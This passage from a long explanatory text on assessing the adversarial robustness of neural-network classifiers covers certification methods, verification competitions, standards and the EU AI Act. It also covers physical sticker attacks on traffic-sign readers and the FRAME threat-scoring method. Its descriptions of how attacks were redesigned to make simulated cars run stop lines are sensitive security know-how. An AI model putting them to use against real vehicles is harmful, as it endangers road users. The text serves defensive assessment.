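Changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so if nearly all the old copies gave "stop", many of the new ones must too. The worst case is a flat border between two labels, lying straight across the attacker's path. The winning share then falls to

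$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers the share from 99% to about 87%, and a change of length 0.58 lowers it to 50%, at which point the vote can change. Cohen and colleagues also showed that proving a larger radius requires knowing more about the network than these probabilities.

The exact value of *p* is unknown, so the assessor has to estimate it from a sample. If 990 of 1,000 copies give "stop", the assessor has to use a lower limit on *p* instead of 0.99. At 99.9% confidence, that limit is about 0.976, which reduces the radius to 0.49. Even if all the copies give "stop", the radius is only 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 pictures could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

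For the invented traffic-sign classifier, an ℓ2 radius of 0.58 is small. If all 3,072 colour values change by the same amount, the radius covers changes of up to about 2.7/255 each, a third of the laboratory attacker's budget. It does not cover turning one black pixel white. The certificate also applies only to the network's vote over many noisy copies of an image, so the car would have to run the network many times for every sign it passes.

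### What researchers can certify now

A third method gives ℓ2 certificates without sampling or splitting, by limiting how fast the network's score can change. In a network with two labels, the sign of a single score *f*(*x*) decides the label. If the score can change by at most *K* per unit of distance, no change to the picture smaller than |*f*(*x*)|/*K* can change the label. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives an upper limit for *K*, but it is usually far too high. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give 1,024, so a score of 0.6 would guarantee a radius of only 0.0006. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds the network from operations that never increase distances, which keeps *K* at 1, so the same score guarantees a radius of 0.6. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained networks with up to two billion parameters this way.

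The table shows some published results. The first three rows come from verifiers and the next two from *LipNeXt*.

| Source | Data | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
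| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues (smoothing, 2019) | ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | 57% | 37% |

The 81.7% is for a budget of 36/255 in ℓ2 distance, which is not directly comparable to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If all 3,072 values change equally, the ℓ2 budget lets each change by only about 0.65/255. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network in the table misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered pictures, an error rate that a carmaker would probably not accept even with a proof of robustness.

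On ImageNet at an ℓ2 distance of 1.0, smoothing achieved much better results in 2019 than Hu and colleagues did in 2026, although its guarantees hold only with high probability. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) claims 32.7% at a radius of 1.5. It also reports 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. By the formula for a plain vote, certifying that radius would require about 10¹⁶ copies to agree unanimously, so the certificate must depend on other parts of the design. An assessor should check the certificate's proof before using the figure.

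### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers each year by running them all on the same problems, on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. In July 2026, eleven teams took part with thirteen tools.

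The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. The share of questions a tool settles is not a certified accuracy, because the people who propose the questions choose how hard they are. For one set, they removed both the pictures that a simple method could prove safe and those for which an attack succeeded.

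The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest, an ImageNet classifier called VGG-16, accounted for only 18 questions, and in some of those the attacker could change only one pixel. The CIFAR-100 networks had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the vision transformers, a more modern design, had fewer than 80,000. A supplier's claim that verifiers handle 138 million parameters would therefore be true, but it wouldn't show a carmaker that a verifier could certify a network of that size at a useful budget.

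One set of verification questions uses three networks that classify 43 types of German traffic sign. The networks have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most of them restricted to +1 or −1. Each network is tested on three pictures at five perturbation budgets, which gives 45 questions, each with an eight-minute limit. Nine pictures are far too few to estimate certified accuracy. With the same limit, testing 1,000 pictures at a single budget could take more than five days on one machine.

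Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for the last-placed tool, whose developer blames a late programming error. The count may miss false proofs, because these are usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. To catch more of them, the organisers include questions with known answers and networks with hidden counterexamples, similar to the adversarial examples that Zimmermann and colleagues planted to test attacks.

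Another problem is that many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while the chip in a car rounds every result, so the two can give different results when scores are nearly tied. The organisers eventually want verifiers to supply proofs that another program can check. Until then, an assessor can run a strong attack on the certified pictures. If the attack succeeds on even one within the budget, either the verifier or its model of the network is wrong.

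### Why an estimate is not a certificate

CLEVER, a score that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates robustness but does not certify it. The program computes the gradient at many random points near a picture and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, to estimate how steeply the correct label's lead can fall. The score is the lead divided by this estimate. If the lead is 2 and the estimated steepest slope is 4, the score is 0.5, which a reader might take as a safe distance. But if the slope is 10 at a point the program didn't sample, the assessor could guarantee a distance of only 0.2.

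Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is a fragile network whose inputs first pass through a staircase function, which rounds each value as in the invented traffic-sign classifier. Every gradient CLEVER samples is zero, so it scores the network as if it were constant and therefore extremely robust.

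CLEVER is meant only for functions whose slope is bounded, and a staircase function has jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, which satisfies the condition. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step, the chance that any value in 100,000 sampled images of 3,072 values each lands on a ramp is about 0.03%. He adds that ordinary rounding in a computer can cause the same failure without any warning to the user.

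*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses the network's raw outputs, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and that random sampling is likely to reach beyond a small masked region. For rounding steps, it proposes BPDA, the workaround that attackers already use. This resolves the staircase example if the assessor knows the step exists. The CLEVER score is still an estimate rather than a proof, so it should not serve as the lower end of a bracket, though it may be useful for comparing similar networks.

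### What official documents require

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that describes existing methods. According to a summary by the certification company Nemko Digital, the report divides these methods into three groups. Statistical methods assess behaviour under varying conditions, formal methods prove properties for all possible inputs, and empirical methods rely on experiments, simulation and expert judgement. A verifier is a formal method, but randomised smoothing is harder to classify because it combines a theorem with random sampling.

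Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), will do the same for statistical methods but is still a draft. The version that went to a vote dates from December 2025, and the voting stage had closed by 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. All three parts are about methods, and none includes a pass mark in its stated scope.

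*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets minimum security requirements for the whole life cycle of an AI system. The standard has 13 principles in five phases, from design to end of life, according to Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223*. Developers must test a system's security before release, but the standard does not specify which attack, distance measure or perturbation budget to use. It also covers threats that evasion tests would miss, such as poisoned training data. According to CADE, national standards organisations approved the standard, and this approval gives it more weight than the technical specification it was based on.

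Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has also published a guide, *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* (2023), which introduces developers to the main attacks and possible defences but contains no test to pass.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against attacks such as poisoning and adversarial examples. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates,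 such as lifts.

Article 15 would not apply directly to the traffic-sign classifier, because cars fall under the EU's rules on vehicle approval. The Act only requires lawmakers to take its requirements into account when they write new rules in that area. Following the ETSI standard does not establish compliance with Article 15 either. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports.

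| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published 2021 | An overview of methods | Which method to use |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | A process for using formal methods | Property, budget, verifier, pass mark |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft, voting closed | A process for using statistical methods | Measure, sample, pass mark |
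| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | Minimum security duties, including testing | Attack, budget, pass mark |
| BSI guide | Published 2023 | Nothing binding | Everything |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | A legal duty to be robust | What counts as "appropriate" |

None of these documents sets both a test and a threshold, so two assessors can follow the same documents and reach very different results. In a hypothetical example, one assessor runs a verifier on 200 traffic-sign pictures at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 and reports a certified accuracy of 87%. Another runs AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on 1,000 pictures at 8/255 and reports a robust accuracy of 54%. Both figures could be correct for the same classifier, and both assessors could show that they chose and documented their methods properly, even though neither tested the classifier on a real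 sign with stickers on it.

A fixed robustness threshold would not suit both a spam filter and a car, and a fixed attack would encourage defences that stop only that attack. Neither problem arises with reporting rules. A standard could require every assessor to state the threat model, the number of pictures, the attack or verifier with its version, and the share of pictures left undecided. Article 15 instructs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, and a reporting rule would be an easy place to start.

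## From laboratory success to harm in a deployed system

Stickers that fool the invented traffic-sign classifier in a digital image do no harm by themselves. The attacker also needs either enough queries to a real car or a good substitute network, and the printed stickers have to work on the road. The rest of the car's software then has to miss the wrong label, and the car's mistake has to cause damage, which it is unlikely to do at an empty junction.

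### Multiplying success rates

Take a new set of invented figures. An attacker makes 100 sticker designs, and 90 of them fool the network in a picture file. Of those 90, 45 still fool it after printing. Of those 45, only 9 fool it in enough consecutive frames for the car to accept the wrong label. Writing *D*, *R* and *T* for success in the digital, printed and tracking tests, the share of designs that pass all three is

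$$P(D)\times P(R\mid D)\times P(T\mid D,R)=0.9\times0.5\times0.2=0.09$$

The vertical bar means "given". The product is correct because each rate counts only designs that passed the earlier tests.

Published rates rarely come in this form. One laboratory attacks picture files, a second prints other designs, and a third studies tracking. Even if all three separately tested the same 100 designs and found rates of 90%, 50% and 20%, the share that passes all three tests could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. It would be 20% if every design that survives tracking also passes the other two tests, which is quite plausible because bold, high-contrast patterns probably help at every step. Multiplying the three rates gives 9% again, but this is right only if designs that pass one test are no more or less likely to pass the next.

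The 9% is also an average over designs, and an attacker needs only one that works. An attacker who picks ten of the 100 designs at random has about a 63% chance of including at least one of the nine that work. An attacker who can first test all 100 on a borrowed car will find all nine.

### What queries and substitutes cost

Attacks on real services can be less effective than published results suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies claim success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Its own direct attacks on commercial cloud services fell short of this, a gap it attributes to several common mistakes in earlier evaluations. Evaluations can also underestimate attacks. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, argue that assessors should account for the time an attack runs on the attacker's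 own computer, and find that certain attacks could then reach notably higher success rates.

The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed method. Among 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences, Apruzzese and colleagues found only three that gave a cost in dollars and none that measured human effort.

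Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can access in their projects. Outsiders could generally either query the model and see its outputs or do neither. The assumptions behind all six of the most-studied attacks, including evasion and poisoning, held in some projects, but researchers often assumed more queries or more access to training data than practitioners reported. Grosse and colleagues add that some attacks need few queries or little access to training data, so companies still need defences.

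The respondents came from social media, online communities and personal contacts, and each described one project. The survey is therefore good evidence that research and practice differ, but it can't show what share of all deployed systems an outsider could query. An outsider can also give input to some systems without a website account, for example by putting a sticker on a sign that a traffic-sign reader will process.

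Operators can make queries much less useful to attackers. In Facebook's spam detection system, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, the first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change affected the outcome. Testing only the network in the last layer would omit most of the defenses a spammer has to evade.

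### A stop sign and a whole driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much of an attack's success survives the rest of a self-driving system. They took three published attacks, called RP2, SIB and FTE, which put printed patterns on a stop sign so that an object detector (a network that locates and labels objects in a picture) no longer finds it. The experiment went as follows:

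1. The team printed full-size signs and filmed them from the roadside viewpoint of an approaching car, from 45 metres away down to 4.
2. They ran the films through four detectors and recorded, for each stretch of about 5 metres, how often each detector found the sign.
3. In a driving simulator, they made the car's detector miss the sign at those rates.
4. Tracking, planning and control software then drove the car towards the stop line at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, ten times for each combination.

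Depending on the attack, the detectors missed the stop sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over all distances. But no attack made the car cross the stop line in any setting where it stopped properly for an unaltered sign.

The averages did not show the distances at which the attacks failed. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, and the car's tracker keeps a sign until the detector has missed it several times in a row. For a tracker that drops a sign after six misses in a row, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

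That calculation treats each frame as independent, as the simulation did. On a real road, successive frames look almost the same, so misses probably cluster, which would make six in a row much more likely. The simulation may therefore have made the attacks look weaker than they are.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks for the whole system. Earlier attackers had trained their patterns on all apparent sign sizes equally. But a sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears with width *s* = *Lf*/*D* to a camera of focal length *f*, and for a car at constant speed, the time it spends near each apparent size is proportional to

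$$\frac{1}{s^2}$$

A car therefore sees the sign at around 30 pixels wide for four times as long as at around 60. The new attacks followed this distribution. They also focused on distances at which the car could still stop, because hiding the sign any later achieves nothing.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original → redesigned | Speed | Runs over the stop line, original → redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
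| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 25 mph | 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 25 mph | 0% → 40% |
| | | 30 mph | 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 25 mph | 0% → 10% |
| | | 30 mph | 0% → 80% |
| | | 35 mph | 0% → 100% |

The 10% required a further adjustment to the attack. The share of missed frames rose by about 18 percentage points on average, while the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose by about 72 points. A modest increase in the attack's success against the network can greatly change the car's behavior if it comes at the right distance.

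Even the original attacks could cause harm. With other settings for the tracker and the brakes, the original FTE attack sent the car over the line in 18% of runs on average, and in 50% with the combination most favourable to the attack. An earlier attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without redesign. The 0% result holds for one task and one configuration of the car, so a carmaker would have to repeat the test with its own software.

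### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, then tested the same three attacks on commercial cars, this time without knowing anything about the cars' networks. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands. They computed each pattern on two substitute detectors and used it on stop signs and 25 mph signs, depending on which signs each car could read. They tested each of the resulting 30 combinations in three drives on the roof of a car park, in sunshine, at 5 miles per hour.

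Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The other two worked all three times, both on the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between networks in the original papers. The attacks also ranked differently than in the laboratory: FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but fooled none of the cars, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

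An average of 6.67% would understate the risk to the owner of the vulnerable car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. The two results are compatible because an attack can work reliably on one car and fail on most others. For an attacker who chooses the target, the most vulnerable model matters more than the average.

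Three drives per combination is also very few. An attack that works on 60% of drives would fail on all three about 6% of the time, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate far below 100%. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. But that share counts every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that all of a brand's models behave alike.

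The team's proposed explanation is memory. Three of the four cars could see a sign for one second, lose sight of it for a minute, and still act on it when they reached its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed during every period long enough for the car to memorise it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed only once. If *f_j* is the success rate in period *j*, and the periods are independent, then

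$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j} f_j,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j}(1-f_j)$$

With five periods and a 50% success rate in each, hiding a sign works about 3% of the time and faking one works about 97% of the time. The success rate averaged over frames is 50% in both cases.

For outdoor attacks made with full knowledge of the detector, the first formula reduces the success rate of RP2 from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB can also fake a stop sign. The per-frame success rate for faking was only about a third of that for hiding, but the second formula puts faking's system-level success rate at 87.6%. An assessor who judged by frames alone would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order. Laboratory rates can also understate the danger.

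Memory alone doesn't explain the road results, however. The attacks never fooled the one car without memory, but they did fool the stop-sign function, which has memory. The formulas also multiply the rates for different distances as if they were unrelated. If the same glare helps the attack throughout the approach, the true rate for hiding a sign is higher than the product.

The low speed limit set for safety on the roof probably worked against the attacker too, and may have lowered the success rate considerably. Suppose the car can see a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to memorise it, and an attack succeeds in 90% of such seconds. At 30 miles per hour, the approach lasts just over two seconds, and by the same formula hiding works 79% of the time. At 5 miles per hour, the approach lasts more than 13 seconds, and hiding works only 24% of the time.

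The roadside attacker wants the car to read a stop sign as a speed limit, which is neither hiding a sign nor faking one. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that the outcome would depend on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. An assessor would have to check this for each car. The two studies also share most of their authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

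### Inputs that are not pictures

Stickers and distances suit a camera but mean little in network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* describes the inputs in that field as highly correlated and constrained. For example, an attacker can't raise the average packet size without also changing the number of packets or bytes.

Wireless communications need a different budget altogether. Suppose a receiver uses a neural network to recognise how a transmitter has encoded data in radio waves. The input is a list of signal measurements with no fixed scale from black to white. Nobody looks at it, so a limit based on what people would notice has no meaning. The attacker can't edit the list either, and has to transmit a signal of their own. In a simple model, the receiver picks up

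$$r=h_s\,s+h_a\,\delta+n$$

Here *s* is the genuine signal, δ is the attacker's signal and *n* is noise. The factors *h_s* and *h_a* describe how each signal's path through the air changes its strength and phase (the position of its peaks and troughs). If an attacker computes the perfect δ for the receiver's input but doesn't know *h_a*, the signal may arrive with the wrong phase and have no effect.

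Power is a more natural budget, but the assessor has to state whether the limit applies at the transmitter or at the receiver, because these are very different threat models. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so an attacker who transmits with 1% of the genuine transmitter's power from a tenth of the distance reaches the receiver with equal power.

An assessor of such a system should specify the attacker's power, position, timing and knowledge of the path, and test over many paths, as makers of printed patches test over many viewing angles. The assessor should also compare the attack with random noise of the same power. If this ordinary jamming causes as many errors, adversarial examples add little to the threat.

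### What is known about actual attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues searched an incident database and also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that are decades old.

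This is useful evidence that simple methods still work, but it can't rule out that some attackers use better ones, because the sample contains pages that the detector was uncertain about. The detector could confidently classify a page well optimised by a gradient attack as harmless, and that page would never reach the experts. The presentation of the paper turns the title's claim into a question, whether real attackers compute gradients, and ends with the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)."

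Surveys ask the defenders directly. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 practitioners, and 24 of them, or 17.3%, said that someone had circumvented an AI system at their organisation. Their descriptions give a less clear picture:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
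| Other attack with no direct link to machine learning | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion cases involved image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job applicants flooded a system with applications to find out what worked. In one poisoning case, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them and delayed or sabotaged the work. None of the descriptions mentions gradients, but most are too short to rule out their use.

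Five attacks among 139 people is 3.6%, but even if the sample had been random, the true share could lie anywhere between about 1.5% and 8%. The sample wasn't random, because Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one devoted to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. People who are especially interested in such attacks, or more likely to notice them, may therefore be over-represented. The survey shows that practitioners report attacks on machine learning and that they worry more about other security problems, but it can't be used to estimate the attack rate for industry as a whole.

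### Why a short record is weak reassurance

Surveys, like incident databases, miss attacks that nobody notices. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their machine learning systems or respond to them. Security staff may have better tools now, but a successful evasion still looks like an ordinary input with an ordinary label. In phishing, the victim may be the first to notice, which is one reason why *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues) examines how people perceive such pages.

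Attackers also change their methods. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker chooses the method that takes the fewest resources to reach the goal. By the same reasoning, attackers who now succeed with old tricks will turn to more demanding methods when defenders block them. Attackers rarely use adversarial examples today partly because they have easier options. Adversarial examples can also become easier to use, since one person can work out an attack and others can download it.

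Attackers can also benefit from research on gradient-based attacks without computing gradients themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows much the same search as a gradient method but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best one. This usually takes more attempts, which is a real obstacle if the operator limits queries but hardly matters if the attacker has a copy of the detector.

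White-box tests give an approximate upper limit on how much worse things could get, because an attacker who knows less can't do better with the same permitted changes. This holds only if the tests cover the whole system. A low rate of fooled frames, for example, doesn't limit the harm from fake signs, because a car that remembers signs needs to detect a fake one only once.

Apruzzese and colleagues defend measures that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, arguing that such attackers are more common. An assessor can show the value of such a measure by reporting two results for the same car and the same permitted stickers. Suppose the hypothetical roadside attacker fools the car on 7 of 40 approaches, and an assessor who has the network's parameters and the tracker's settings fools it on 31. The first result measures the present danger from that attacker. The car is safe on the other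 24 approaches only as long as nobody outside the company learns what the assessor knows.

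## Scoring and ranking threats

Suppose the maker of the invented car can afford to fix only one weakness in its traffic-sign classifier this year. The assessor has measured a robust accuracy of 54% against the laboratory attacker and found that stickers work on 7 of 40 approaches. These figures don't settle which weakness to fix first, because that depends on the harm an attack would do in a year:

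$$\text{expected harm}=N\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})\times H$$

*N* is the expected number of attempts and *H* is the average damage from a successful one. Robust accuracy helps estimate only the middle term, and only for evasion by one kind of attacker, so it doesn't cover poisoning. An attack on image files could succeed every time and still rank last if nobody outside the company can get a file into the car. Threat scoring systems are meant to fill in the missing terms, usually with ratings that people can give from what they know about the system.

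### From a questionnaire to a risk score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a largely automated method for ranking attacks on any machine learning system. The assessor first chooses one threat actor, such as a customer or an employee, because different people have different access. Someone who knows the system then answers 33 questions, which require no knowledge of adversarial attacks. The first 11 are about how severe various kinds of harm would be, the next 18 are about what makes attacks feasible, such as how easily this actor could alter the training data, and the last four are about the model and its task. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system, and the first 29 answers are converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

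FRAME combines these answers with a fixed map that links each of 78 attack types to the feasibility factors it depends on and the impacts it causes. Only five of the types are evasion attacks. The others poison the training data or the model, extract private information or slow the system down. An assessor who uses the map will therefore at least consider poisoning, which has no stage in the scheme of Zhou and colleagues.

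For each attack *a*, the program multiplies the scores *s*(*f*) of the relevant factors, then multiplies the result by the score for the way the attacker would deliver the attack, *m*, which is either digital or physical:

$$F_m(a)=s_m\prod_{f\in M_F(a)}s(f)$$

It then takes the logarithm, which reduces the influence of extremely high values, and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1:

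$$\tilde F_m(a)=\frac{\log\big(F_m(a)+\varepsilon\big)-\min_m}{\max_m-\min_m}$$

Here ε is a small number that prevents the logarithm of zero, and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. The likelihood of success for each route is this feasibility times a success rate from published studies, *SR*. The program combines the two routes and multiplies the result by the impact *I*:

$$L_m=\tilde F_m\cdot SR_m,\qquad L=1-(1-L_{\text{dig}})(1-L_{\text{phys}}),\qquad S=\min(10\,L\,I,\;10)$$

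If the digital likelihood is 0.3 and the physical one 0.2, for example, *L* is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

The printed formula for impact appears to contain an error. It multiplies together 1 − *s*(*i*) for every impact *i* of the attack, so an attack with the worst possible impact would get a risk score of zero. But Shapira and colleagues write that the impact score increases with severity, which suggests that the formula should be

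$$I(a)=1-\prod_{i\in M_I(a)}\big(1-s(i)\big)$$

Finally, the program sets an attack's score to zero if the chosen actor cannot carry it out. White-box attacks score zero unless the actor has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings. Attacks that need the model's output scores also score zero if the actor sees only the model's decisions.

### Ranking three attacks on the traffic-sign classifier

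The roadside attacker sees only final labels, so they can't use white-box or score-based attacks. The table compares three of the remaining attacks, using invented inputs and a shortened list of factors. The attacker can't feed image files into the car, so every digital feasibility score is zero. Rescaling these scores would mean dividing zero by zero, so the example sets the digital likelihood to zero. It also assumes that ε is 0.0001, that the least feasible physical attack has a product of zero and that the most feasible one is in the table.

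| | Label-only evasion | Evasion by transfer | Backdoor in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing stickers on a sign | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Getting past checks on inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Seeing the network's decisions | 0.5 | | |
| Finding similar training pictures | | 1.0 | |
| Knowing about the model | | 0.25 | |
| Altering the training data | | | 0.1 |
| Getting past checks on training data | | | 0.25 |
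| Product of the factors | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Feasibility after rescaling | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Success rate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Impact | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **Risk score out of 10** | **2.4** | **1.5** | **4.9** |

The backdoor comes first because of the logarithm, even though its product is only a twentieth of the label-only attack's. If the program used the products directly, the label-only attack would come first, with about six times the backdoor's score. The scores also depend on ε. Reducing it to 0.00000001 raises the backdoor's score from 4.9 to 6.7, even if the car and the attacker stay the same. Shapira and colleagues describe ε only as small, so another team that rebuilt the method from the formula could get different scores and even a different order.

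Rescaling also makes the scores relative. If the carmaker made every attack ten times less feasible, the label-only attack would still have the highest feasibility, 1.00, and still score 2.4. The scores can therefore help rank one actor's attacks on one system, but they can't show that a system has become safer or that one system is safer than another. Shapira and colleagues suggest scoring each model in a larger system separately and merging the results into one list, but with this rescaling, the list could rank a minor weakness in a well-protected model above a serious one in an open model.

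The feasibility scores aren't probabilities either. A rating of 0.1 for altering the training data means "very hard", and nobody has checked that such attempts succeed one time in ten. Because the program multiplies the ratings, an attack gets a lower score when the map splits its requirements into more parts. Four requirements rated 0.8 give a score of 0.41, and eight give 0.17.

FRAME's 33 questions don't cover whether the actor would want to carry out the attack, how many such actors exist, or whether they have an easier method. FRAME therefore estimates what could happen if the actor tried the attack, which is only part of the threat. Gilmer and colleagues would probably object to the omission of easier methods, since anyone can knock over a stop sign instead of altering it to fool a neural network.

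### Success rates borrowed from the literature

The success rates come from a dataset that Shapira and colleagues built by searching for papers from 2010 onwards in selected journals and conferences. ChatGPT extracted the attacks from each paper, along with the attacker's knowledge, the model, the test data and the success rate. If no record matches the assessed system exactly, the program relaxes the criteria step by step and takes a weighted average:

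$$SR=\frac{\sum_i w_iB_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*B_i* is the average success rate at step *i*, and *w_i* is a weight that is larger for closer matches. The 30% for the label-only attack could come from two steps. If sticker attacks on other sign readers succeed 35% of the time and have a weight of 3, while physical attacks on image classifiers in general succeed 15% of the time and have a weight of 1, the weighted average is (3 × 0.35 + 0.15)/4 = 0.30.

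The researchers checked 50 random records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. A fifth of the information may therefore be wrong, although a wrong publication year matters much less than a wrong success rate. Coverage is also uneven, with computer vision accounting for 56% of the papers and attacks that slow down or disable a system for only 4% of the records. FRAME still ranked such attacks among the five greatest risks in several of its test applications, so their scores may rest on very few studies.

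Even accurate records would be hard to apply to a new system. The dataset's listed fields don't include the perturbation budget or the number of queries, so the average can combine strict tests with lenient ones. Journals also tend to publish successful attacks. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks on commercial cars, the success rate fell from an average of 51.6% in the original papers to 6.67%. An assessor who used the first figure instead of the second would overestimate the likelihood nearly eightfold.

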